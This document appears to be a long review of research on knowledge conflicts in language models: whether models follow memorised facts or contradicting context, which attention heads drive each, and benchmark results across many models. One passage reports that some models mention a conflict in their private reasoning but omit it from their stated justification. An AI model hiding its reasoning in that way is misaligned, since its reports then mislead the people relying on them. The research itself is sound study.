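Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions of the same size. In Qwen3, post-training reduced the share of memorised answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points. In Ministral-3 Instruct, it increased the share by 20.9 points, and by 41.4 points for capitals. In the Ministral-3 Reasoning models, it reduced the share by 5.0 points.

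These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On book authors, post-training lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-weight Ministral-3 Instruct. *Rewired or Gated?* found that instruction tuning made models more resistant to false statements, but the Qwen3 results show that post-training does not always have this effect.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same plain text, without the formatting that chat models normally receive, and allowed only ten tokens for an answer. This keeps the comparison fair in one sense, but it puts post-trained models in an unfamiliar setting and leaves reasoning models too few tokens to reason. The results may not hold in ordinary use.

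### How the wording changes the answer

The phrasing of the question had the largest effect in the study. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement and changed only the words after it. Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital when the prompt ended in the question-and-answer form. It gave the real capital 71.0% of the time when the prompt ended "The capital of Poland is", with the country changed each time, and 95.0% of the time when it ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

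The study's abstract gives 80 percentage points as the largest effect of wording. This figure appears to come from a test of Pythia models alone, which measured how often they gave the false capital. The 95-point figure comes from the test of all 31 models, which measured how often they gave the real one. GPT-2 was the only model family in which wording had a modest effect, of 7 to 16 points.

The original prompt left unclear whether the answer should come from memory or from the text, and the models may be responding to signals about this in the other wordings. In ordinary writing, "of course" usually introduces something widely known, so the real capital is a sensible continuation. A passage followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, where the answer should come from the text. A figure from one wording therefore cannot show how biased a model is in general. On the question-and-answer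 prompt, Qwen3-14B seems to make no use of memorised facts, but with either of the other two endings it usually gives the memorised answer.

When the researchers replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the claim, all 31 models gave the false answer more often. The median rise was 19 percentage points, and Qwen3-Base-8B went from 39% to 97%. One-sentence tests may therefore overstate how strongly a model would resist a false claim in a realistic document.

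Something other than the passage's coherence could also explain the result. Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this irrelevant text raised the share of false capitals from 29% to 93%. When the false statement came after the irrelevant text, right before the question, the share was only 41%. Outside the Pythia family, the irrelevant text had mixed effects, and in one Ministral-3 model it reduced the share of false capitals by 39 percentage points. Only the coherent passage had the same effect in all the models.

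Two further tests on Pythia suggest that some apparent use of context is little more than copying. When the prompt contained the false statement twice, every model chose the false capital at least 85% of the time. When the researchers changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", the rate at which Pythia-12B preferred the city named in the prompt fell from 51% to 9%. Pythia-160M still preferred that city 97% of the time, so it was copying the name despite the word "not".

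### From the country's name to the answer

Several studies have traced how the two answers develop inside a model. A common method, the logit lens, takes the running total after a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score for each token. Repeating this after each layer shows when "Warsaw" or "London" starts to lead. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) caution in *Competition of Mechanisms* that the method can misjudge which words matter, especially in early layers, because those layers need not store information in the form that the final matrix reads.

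The resulting account has three steps. First, the early layers build up information about each word. Ortu and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 model on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In the early layers, the true answer, which the model has to recall, showed up most strongly at the position of the subject, "iPhone", while the false answer, which is already in the prompt, showed up at its own position, "Google".

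Next, attention carries information from the question to the last position, where the model will produce its answer. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao et al., 2024) showed this in GPT-2 XL by blocking attention from the last position to chosen parts of the prompt. Blocking the words that ask for a capital did harm in the early to middle layers, and blocking the country's name in the question did harm somewhat later. The last position apparently receives information about the kind of answer needed before information about the country.

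Finally, heads in the middle and late layers collect the two candidate answers. When the model was going to give the real capital, blocking its attention to the false city made that answer more likely, while blocking its attention to the country's name in the false statement made it less likely. In the Poland prompt, the model therefore retrieves "Warsaw" partly from the word "Poland" in the false statement that the capital is London.

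Ortu and colleagues found that the false answer began to pull ahead of the true one after the fifth of GPT-2's twelve layers, and that attention contributed more to its lead than the feed-forward layers did. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to all their model families and found that the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about the same capital. It chose the true one 97.6% of the time, even though the false statement was closer to the question. Blocking attention showed that the model now copied the answer from the true statement instead of retrieving it from the country's name, so memory can influence an answer by affecting which statement the model copies. Fusion-in-Decoder similarly favoured the original answer when its passages disagreed.

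### Separate heads for memory and context

Jin and colleagues concluded that the conflict arises when memory heads and context heads send different answers to the last position, and that the two sets of heads are largely separate. To test this, they developed PH3, a method that removes heads of one kind.

To measure how much each head supports the false city, the researchers run the model on the normal prompt and again with the false city replaced by a blank token. They then rerun the normal prompt, giving one head its output from the blank run and holding the others at their normal outputs. The change in the final scores is the measure of that head's support. They use a similar procedure to find the memory heads. They then remove selected heads by setting their outputs to zero.

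Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average use of memory on capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only tests on capitals, but removing them also had some effect on other facts. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorised answers rose from 42% to 74% for official languages but only from 42% to 53% for continents. They did not test whether removing the heads damaged the models' other abilities.

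### What memory heads actually do

Ortu and colleagues found that the most influential memory heads in GPT-2 favour the true answer mainly by suppressing the false one. Two heads accounted for about 70% of all the head contributions that favoured the true answer. Both attended mainly to the false word in the prompt and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of the true answer.

Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false word by five increased true answers from 4% to about 50%. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result, then tested whether the heads suppress only false words or any copied word. They replaced the false statement with a true one, so that copying would give the right answer. If the heads suppressed only false words, strengthening them should not have reduced accuracy. But with the attention multiplied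 by ten, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B each gave the right answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B often answered "the" or "also" instead.

These heads therefore seem to reduce copying in general, whether or not the copied statement is true. A high rate of memorised answers could mean that a model recalls facts strongly or that it copies weakly.

Campregher and colleagues also found that in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Apple A5" contains the name of the company that developed it. With the two heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time on these prompts but only 23% on the rest. In many of the apparent cases of recall, the model may have copied the answer from the subject's name. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which suggests that more of its true answers were recalled.

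The heads' roles also depended on the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, one head favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a search over all the prompts together could easily miss it. Campregher and colleagues saw less of this specialisation in GPT-2, but they compared only two models, which also differed in design, so they could not establish that size was the cause.

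### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that an attention head's role can change even when the subject stays the same. They gave the small model Gemma-2B prompts about capitals containing either a single false sentence or a fluent false passage, and removed one head at a time.

The four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false city in the one-sentence prompts were memory heads, since their presence made the false answer less likely. One version of the paper labels them context heads, which does not fit its own numbers. With the fluent passage, two of the four had the opposite effect when removed. For example, removing one of them raised the false city's probability by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

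Removing several heads together also helped less than expected. With the fluent passage, the real capital had a probability of 0.03 before any heads were removed. Removing the best context head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing each of the ten alone had helped. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, and some of them then behave differently.

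Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mathematical model of a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. The first head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second can use these records to find the word that followed an earlier mention and copy it, and it can also look at the subject and output a stored fact. When the prompt supports both, the stored fact wins if

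e^(C₂) × C₄ > e^(C₁) × C₃

Here C₁ and C₂ are the strengths of the head's attention to the word it could copy and to the subject, respectively. C₃ and C₄ are the strengths with which it outputs the copied word and the stored fact. The exponentials appear because attention converts these strengths into shares the same way a model converts token scores into probabilities. The same head both copies words and recalls facts, so whether it counts as a memory head or a context head depends on the input.

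This toy model also shows why removing heads can fail. Suppose the second head usually copies, and a researcher wants the model to output the stored fact. Removing the first head takes away the records needed for copying, so the second head outputs the fact instead. But the second head looks like a context head in the unmodified model, and a method that removes both heads also removes the fact.

### Running the model twice

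Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid this problem. It starts with only four examples, each written with no false statement, with a single false sentence and with a fluent false passage. The method strengthens or weakens each attention head and scores the head by how much the change helps the desired answer. It keeps only heads for which the change does no harm in any of the three forms, and selects the best five or ten.

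To answer a new prompt, the method first runs the model unchanged and saves the outputs of the selected heads. It then runs the model again and adds a multiple of each saved output to that head's new output. A positive multiple strengthens the head's original contribution, and a negative one cancels it. In the toy example, the second head's saved output is mostly the copied word, so subtracting it leaves the stored fact.

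The table shows accuracy on true answers, averaged over the six kinds of fact that Fouilhé and colleagues later used. Every prompt contained a fluent false passage, except in the first column of figures. "One run" uses the same selection of heads but scales their outputs directly during a single run.

| Model | No false passage, unmodified | Unmodified | PH3 | One run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
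| Gemma-2B | 78.1% | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5% | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.7% | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 77.0% | 1.8% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Phi-2 | 62.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| StableLM 2 | 59.8% | 0.0% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 63.5% |

The false passage almost eliminated true answers, but JuICE restored most of them, so the models had not lost the facts when they followed the passage. Telling the models to ignore the passage and rely on memory was much less effective, with an average accuracy of 10.5% in Gemma-2B and 3.7% in Llama 3 8B. Two runs did better than one in all six models, though by only about three points in OLMo.

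Without any false statement in the prompt, StableLM 2 correctly completed only 6.3% of prompts about book authors. With JuICE, it completed 56.2%, and 76.6% when the prompt contained a single false sentence. The model must have stored many authors that it did not produce when given the plain prompt. A control like the one Fouilhé and colleagues used can therefore underestimate what a model knows, and some answers that seem to reflect missing knowledge may be cases of context overriding memory.

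JuICE can also push a model toward using the context. Li and colleagues tested this partly with instructions such as "Write a quote that ends in the word 'early': Better late than". The unmodified models followed such instructions only about a quarter to a third of the time, which shows a strong bias toward memorised phrases. JuICE raised Gemma-2B's rate from 26.5% to 74.6%. The gains were smaller on Longpre and colleagues' test, which swaps names in passages. Llama 3 8B rose from 18.5% to 35.3% and StableLM 2 only from 10.4% to 13.0%.

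The second run adds computing time, and saving the outputs takes extra memory. The user also has to decide in advance which source the model should follow, because JuICE can strengthen either answer but does not determine which one is right.

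## Realistic documents that contradict the model

A passage with a swapped name or a one-line false statement gives a model some evidence that the text is unreliable. Researchers have also tested documents that read like ordinary prose, and models usually follow these even when they contradict facts the models have memorised. Since at least 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether models generally follow memory or context when the two conflict.

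One reading is that models have a standing bias towards memorised facts, which a good enough document can overcome. The other is that a model's answer depends on how plausible the document is, how firmly the fact is memorised and what the task requires. Under either reading, models would sometimes answer from memory, but the two predict different mistakes. If models have a standing bias, they should wrongly keep a memorised answer more often than they wrongly accept a false document, given equal opportunities for both. Under the second reading, either mistake could be more common.

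### Passages written from scratch

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that clumsily written documents explained much of the tendency of models in earlier tests to keep their memorised answers when a document contradicted them. They studied eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of their questions came from PopQA, a collection of simple factual questions built from Wikidata.

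The researchers first asked each model a question without any document and had it write its answer with some background. Then they chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. For example, one passage gives Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a government website and a royal palace as evidence. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, the researchers showed each model its own background text and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, because this meant its memory was not firm.

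When the researchers only swapped names in the background text, the models tended to keep the memorised answer. One altered passage placed the Washington Monument in London, "USA's capital", and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." When the passages were written from scratch, the models nearly always switched to the passage's answer. Given two such passages and none supporting the memorised answer, seven of the eight models had memorisation ratios between 1.7% and 8.9% on PopQA, and the eighth, PaLM 2, had 15.8%. Xie and colleagues read 50 of the cases where a model had kept its memorised answer. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that did not directly contradict the memorised answer.

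They attribute the difference to coherence. But the new passages, like the one about Néma, also repeat the false answer and add evidence for it, so the models may have been responding to the amount of support as well as to the coherence.

### One passage on each side

Xie and colleagues next gave the models both passages, one supporting the memorised answer and one contradicting it. The models then gave the memorised answer much more often. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

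The rise is not surprising, because the memorised answer now also had a document supporting it. With one passage on each side, a model with no preference should have a ratio of 50%. The eight models ranged from 43.0% for ChatGPT to 65.4% for GPT-4 on PopQA, and the average of 54% shows a weak preference at most. Two equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out in the odds equation and leave only the prior odds, so a reader with a firm memory should choose the memorised answer nearly every time. By that standard, most of these models relied on memory too little.

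GPT-4 provides the strongest evidence of a real preference for memorised answers. On questions about the most popular subjects, it gave the memorised answer about 80% of the time. Even when two passages contradicted the memorised answer and only one supported it, GPT-4's memorisation ratio was 50.3%, compared with 30.0% for ChatGPT.

The order of the passages mattered more than their content in some models. Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when that passage came second. GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two percentage points.

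### Facts altered by degrees

A test that includes only false documents cannot compare the two kinds of mistake, because a model could score perfectly by ignoring every document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore also includes cases where the document is right and the model is wrong. Its roughly 1,300 questions cover drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places, and each comes with an excerpt containing the answer.

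They recorded each model's answer without the excerpt, then supplied the excerpt either unchanged or with its answer altered by a chosen amount. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places to three degrees, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

| Model | Model right, document wrong: kept memory | Model right, document wrong: followed document | Model wrong, document right: kept memory | Model wrong, document right: followed document |
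|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 5.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% | 79.3% |

(The remaining answers matched neither source. The paper also prints "context bias" rates exactly half as large as those in the third column, apparently because it divides by a larger set of questions.)

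All six models wrongly accepted documents far more often than they wrongly kept a memorised answer, the opposite of what a general preference for memory would predict. They also followed true documents much more often than false ones, so they were not copying indiscriminately. Some of that difference may arise because a model's memory is probably weaker on the questions it gets wrong.

The models followed a document less often the further its answer was from their own. For models whose token probabilities were available, Wu and colleagues also found that the higher the probability of a model's unaided answer, the less often it switched to the document's answer. A ten-point rise in that probability went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in the rate of switching, depending on the model and subject. Both results fit the weighing account, though the effect of confidence is modest. Even the steepest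 slope implies that a model certain of its answer would follow the document only 45 points less often than one with no confidence.

The models' probabilities also contained information about which answers were correct that the models did not fully use. For each model, Wu and colleagues ranked the answers given without documents by confidence, separately ranked those given with documents, and chose the higher-ranked answer to each question. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, although the model's memorised answers were wrongly kept about four times as often. Switching to memorised answers at random until that mistake was equally common gave an accuracy of only 57.5%.

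Their documents contained many more errors than ordinary search results, so the rates do not apply to everyday use. This problem affects the comparison between the two kinds of mistake less, because each rate has its own denominator.

### Real documents and mistaken memories

People often give models documents to correct outdated or mistaken knowledge. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested this case with genuine text from six question collections. Their method has three stages:

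1. The model answers each question without a document.
2. The researchers discard questions that the model got right, and those where its answer does not contradict the document, for instance because it is only too broad.
3. The model answers again with the document. The researchers sort the responses into correct answers, the old wrong answer and new wrong answers.

One model believed that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, for example, and then read a passage about his falling ill with cholera.

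The three main models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, kept their original wrong answer from memory in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On average, Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer 77.0% of the time, its original answer 1.6% and a new wrong answer 21.3%. More than 90% of its remaining errors were therefore new, and ordinary misreading probably accounts for many of them.

These low rates may partly reflect the choice of questions. A wrong answer is often a guess, and a guess should be easier to override than a well-learned fact. In one of Jeripity Venkata's tests, the prompt quoted the model's earlier answer and then contradicted it. Llama 4 Maverick followed the contradiction 83.0% of the time when its earlier answer had been wrong, but 56.6% when it had been right. The other four models showed much smaller differences.

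### When the wrong answer is also in the document

Models rarely kept their old answers, but Kortukov and colleagues found that they were more likely to do so when the old answer also appeared in the document. For example, one question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model kept its original answer, "Beyoncé".

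When Llama 2 7B kept its memorised answer, that answer appeared somewhere in the document in 32% to 88% of cases, depending on the collection, compared with 5% to 28% across all cases. Its presence raised the chance that the model would keep it by 4 to 11 percentage points. This effect, which Kortukov and colleagues call parametric bias, suggests that a model's memory makes it more likely to misread a document in favour of the answer it already had.

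They tested the explanation by masking the old answer in the documents. Llama 2 7B's rate of keeping that answer on Natural Questions fell from 1.4% to 0.7%, but its rate of correct answers did not rise, so the model had mostly replaced the old answer with another wrong one. This suggests that it had trouble reading those documents even without the influence of memory.

They also added the old answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". Llama 2 7B now kept the old answer 12.5% of the time on Natural Questions, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. The model should have ignored text with that label. But the added words came right before the question, where a model may copy almost any name, so some of the effect may not involve memory.

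The documents in this study always contained the right answer, and the models date from 2023. Real search results are messier and may mention the old answer more often, which would create more opportunities for parametric bias.

### Models released in 2026

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B, on questions the models could already answer. They started with 150 psychology, economics and health questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. For each question, one model picked the most tempting wrong answer and another wrote a document to support it.

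The models gave the document's answer in most cases on these questions, and also on Xie and colleagues' collection. The exception was FaithEval, a collection of openly counterfactual claims, where the models more often rejected the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their memorised answers most often. Weak memories cannot easily explain these results, because the researchers had selected facts that all five models had memorised. The document's plausibility seems to matter more, since the same models more often rejected openly false claims.

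Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. In every model, the responses that mentioned it were more likely to keep the memorised answer. The models wrote a short justification before choosing, so noticing the conflict may have helped them keep that answer, but having memorised the fact more firmly could also explain both. Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their private reasoning but left it out of the justification.

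Classifying each answer as either memorised or contextual also hides some useful responses. When Luo and colleagues placed the false documents in realistic writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the false claim.

### What the task asks for

*Task Matters* kept the conflicting fact the same and changed what the model had to do with it. Suppose a model's memorised answer is that ejected boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity formed them, and an implausible one that an alien dance party did. The model might have to copy a sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from memory or report both views.

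Conflict between the passage and the model's memory made little difference to copying. On questions that the model should answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. On questions that it should answer from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a supporting passage. A general preference for memory could explain why the model relied on memory when it should have used the passage, but not why it also relied on the passage when it should have used memory.

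Jeripity Venkata's five models almost always followed a document when told to use only that document, which seems to conflict with the loss on passage-only questions. But his documents were single sentences that stated the answer, so the task was close to copying, and *Task Matters* also found little effect on copying.

A model's memorised knowledge can also affect how it grades answers. In a check on 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with a human grader less than two humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). It marked down one answer for giving dangerous advice, although the answer faithfully repeated a passage recommending motor oil for toothache. Luo and colleagues also used a model as a judge, so such errors could affect their counts of how often models disclosed a conflict.

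Many everyday requests do not specify a source. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, gave nine models up to 50 facts from a Wikipedia article and asked them to describe the topic. Even with 30 facts or more, about a third of the models' sentences came from outside the supplied text. The supplied facts did not conflict with what the models had memorised, and a user might welcome the additions.

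### Three situations, three predictors

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies disagree because they examine three different situations, which he calls regimes. When a model sees one document, the quality of the document should matter most. When the model has already given its own answer, or another passage supports that answer, the strength of the memory should matter most. When the instructions name a source, the task should determine which source the model uses.

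He tested the framework on 450 PopQA questions, divided into three groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views. When the models were given a single contradicting sentence, the subject's fame made little difference except in Llama 4 Maverick, which followed the sentence 94.7% of the time for obscure subjects and 72.0% for famous ones. Fame mattered more when the models had already given their own answers in an earlier turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then accepted the contradiction 95.3% of the time for obscure subjects and 71.7% for famous ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash differed little between the two groups, at 96.0% and 94.5%.

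GPT-5.5 also followed the contradiction less often when its earlier answer appeared as a separate turn in the conversation (84.0%) than when the prompt quoted that answer (98.2%).

The framework is useful for sorting experiments, but these tests support only part of it. Every document was a single sentence, so the tests do not show that quality matters most when a model sees one document. The contradiction in the literature is also smaller than it looks. Jeripity Venkata describes Longpre and colleagues' readers as ignoring the document about 47% of the time, but on Natural Questions about 47% of answers followed the document.

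### Long contexts and chains of facts

A relevant passage may be only a small part of a long prompt. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Harnessing the Unseen* with two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they chose 300 questions that it answered the same way every time. They then gave it a passage that either supported or contradicted its answer, padded with irrelevant text.

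Both models found the passage's answer less often when it contradicted their memory. As the padding grew, memorised answers became more common, and the gap between supporting and contradicting passages reached 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Padding could have this effect without increasing the models' preference for memory, because it also makes the passage harder to find. When a model fails to find the passage, its prior odds stay the same, so it is more likely to give the memorised answer than if it had found a contradicting passage.

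Fu and colleagues also tested STRING, a change to how models represent positions in long texts. It improved answers that depended on the context but worsened those that depended on memory, including when the context was irrelevant.

Using a new fact as one step in an argument is harder than repeating it. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a test made up of 1,500 questions that each require several facts. One question is where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. A model will get this wrong if its memorised answer for prime minister is still Rishi Sunak. The researchers asked the model about each fact ten times and counted the fact as known if the correct answer was the most common response. They then gave the model the facts it lacked.

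The table shows scores before and after the researchers added these facts to the prompt. A response passes only if the final answer is right and the reasoning agrees with every necessary fact.

| Model | Wikipedia facts | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% → 13.1% | 18.7% → 18.1% | 34.8% → 33.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% → 83.6% | 17.4% → 18.3% | 48.3% → 49.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3% → 77.7% | 27.2% → 27.8% | 68.8% → 70.7% |
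| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9% → 70.8% | 35.9% → 36.8% | 79.3% → 86.4% |

Feng and colleagues stress that updated facts can worsen performance. But when they only added the facts to the prompt, the largest drop in any of the seven models was 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Performance fell more with other methods, such as longer reasoning in the smaller Qwen3 models.

The small gains in programming and mathematics are weak evidence of memory bias. The models already knew more of the facts in these subjects, so the updates had less to add. In programming, the thinking model o4-mini's reasoning was consistent with all the necessary facts 77.0% of the time, but it passed only 40.6% of the time, so the main difficulty was writing a working program. Models also failed to use facts they already knew, even when there was no conflict. When a model lacks a fact, it may never have learned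 any answer, in which case no memorised answer competes with the update.

Irrelevant updates had a larger effect on some models. When the prompt combined the missing facts for 500 Wikipedia questions, Qwen3 1.7B fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1 mini stayed at 70.8%. As with Fu and colleagues' padding, the smaller model may have had trouble finding the right fact.

### Preference or weighing

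A standing preference for memory can explain GPT-4's resistance on popular subjects, parametric bias in reading, and GPT-5.2's use of memory when answering questions about a passage. It cannot explain why models in ClashEval accepted false documents so much more often than they rejected true ones, or why recent models abandoned facts they had memorised well. So the strong version of the first claim, that models usually favour memory over context, is false for realistic documents under ordinary prompts.

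Weighing better explains these results and the effects of confidence, fame and the size of an alteration. It also explains much of the apparent preference for memory, because a well-established fact should be harder to overturn. But this doesn't mean that models weigh evidence well. Llama 2 7B is sensitive to the order of the passages, even though order has nothing to do with reliability, and repetition can also sway models. In *Task Matters*, models received passages on both sides and had to report both answers. When the researchers repeated the contradicting passage, the share of errors that gave only its answer rose from 23.1% to 48.1%, although the repetition added no evidence.

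How readily models accept a claim also depends on its wording. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl et al., 2026) tested 16 models on 3,462 false facts expressed in 19 ways. Appeals to authority were unusually persuasive, while hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief were unusually weak, as they would be to a careful reader. But the models also gave more credence to claims phrased as commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), emotional outbursts or sentences addressed to a child, although none of these makes a claim more likely to be true.

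## Small transformers trained from scratch

Tests on released models can show that a model favours a memorised fact, but they seldom show why, because outsiders usually do not know how often the fact appeared in the training data or what text surrounded it. Some researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on data they made themselves. They can then study what makes a model rely on facts stored in its weights, and whether memorising harms its performance on unfamiliar inputs.

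### Two ways to reduce the same error

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training example had eight drawings, each followed by its numeric label, and a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training.

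In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight. The model could then find the label by in-weights learning, which means recalling it from earlier sequences, or by in-context learning, which means finding a matching drawing and copying the label beside it. Both give the right answer, so both reduce the loss, the measure of error used in training. In the other sequences the drawings were random, and the model usually had to recall the label.

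The researchers tested the two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters the model had never seen, so it could get the labels only from the context. To test in-weights learning, they kept the usual labels but left the queried character out of the context.

Increasing the proportion of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. So did increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by adding rotated and mirrored copies. In-context learning also improved when a character could have several labels, as a word can have several meanings, and when the drawings of each character varied more. These changes make a stored label harder to learn or less reliable, or make the context more useful.

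The random sequences resemble the training passages without an answer that made Longpre and colleagues' readers rely more on memory.

When every character was equally common, no model was good at both memorising characters and learning new ones from context. In natural language, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. When characters followed that distribution, a single model memorised the ten most common ones and could still learn new ones from context, but it never memorised the rare ones. This could plausibly explain why Pythia resisted false capitals mainly for countries that its training text mentioned often.

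The researchers also trained recurrent neural networks, an older design, on the same data. None of them learned in context, so transformers were the only models here that could use the context for new characters. Reliance on weights is therefore not unique to transformers.

### In-context learning that fades

Those experiments stopped after 500,000 training steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran most of theirs for 50 million, using only bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared while the training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change. The disappearance is surprising because the context always contained the answer, and the model could have solved the task by copying it.

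Deeper models showed no consistent advantage. In-context learning faded more slowly with more characters or a wider model, and it faded later when the frequencies had a language-like spread. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the fading, but it left the model with little or no in-weights learning. Applying the penalty only to the feed-forward layers, which may store facts, helped, but applying it only to attention did not. The researchers take this as evidence that in-context and in-weights learning compete for room in the network.

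Competition between copying and memorising does not explain why memorising replaces copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention always gives some weight to drawings that do not match, so copying leaves a small error that memorising can eventually remove.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (a different Chan), turn a similar idea into a theory. Their simplified model makes one prediction from memory and one from context, and learns which to trust for each input. The loss from memory shrinks as examples accumulate. Ignoring a small remainder,

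loss from memory ≤ loss from noisy labels + (C − 1)/2 × ln(N)/N

where C is the number of possible labels and N is the number of times the model has seen the same query. The loss from context has a floor that depends on how many irrelevant examples the context contains, and more training cannot lower it.

With the settings the researchers use to illustrate their theory, and one irrelevant example among eight, the loss from context stays between 0.03 and 0.14. The loss from memory is at most about 0.22 after 100 examples and 0.014 after 10,000, so memory must eventually have the lower loss for anything the model sees often enough. When the researchers trained real transformers, in-context learning faded first for common classes. It lasted throughout training when they made the inputs too noisy for memorising to work well.

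The theory does not settle what happens when both strategies could in principle be perfect, as they could in the 2023 experiments where fading occurred.

### A mixture of memory and copying

A later study by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that takes over uses memory to choose among the labels in the context. It reproduced the fading in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. When the right label was missing from the context, the fully trained model did barely better than chance. When the label was present but beside the wrong character, the model picked it 98.7% of the time.

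The researchers also swapped the labels of the two characters in the context, creating a small knowledge conflict. Early in training, the model mostly followed the context, but by the end it gave the memorised label essentially every time. This memory bias developed even though no training example had rewarded ignoring the context.

A reader that worked this way would rarely give a memorised answer after a researcher removed every mention of it from the text, but would favour that answer when the text contained both it and a rival answer. Fusion-in-Decoder behaved like this when Chen, Zhang and Choi altered all of its passages and then only half of them. Llama 2 7B was also more likely to keep an old wrong answer when the document mentioned it. The resemblance suggests that tests which delete the original answer can miss much of the influence of memorisation, though it does not prove that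 these models share the same mechanism.

The small model's two strategies share most of their parts. At first, the model copies labels the way Li and colleagues' toy model copies words, with first-layer heads recording which drawing came before each label. Later, these heads attend to their own position instead of the preceding drawing. The second layer hardly changes during the switch. It still finds a label and copies it, but now finds it by the label's stored link to the queried character.

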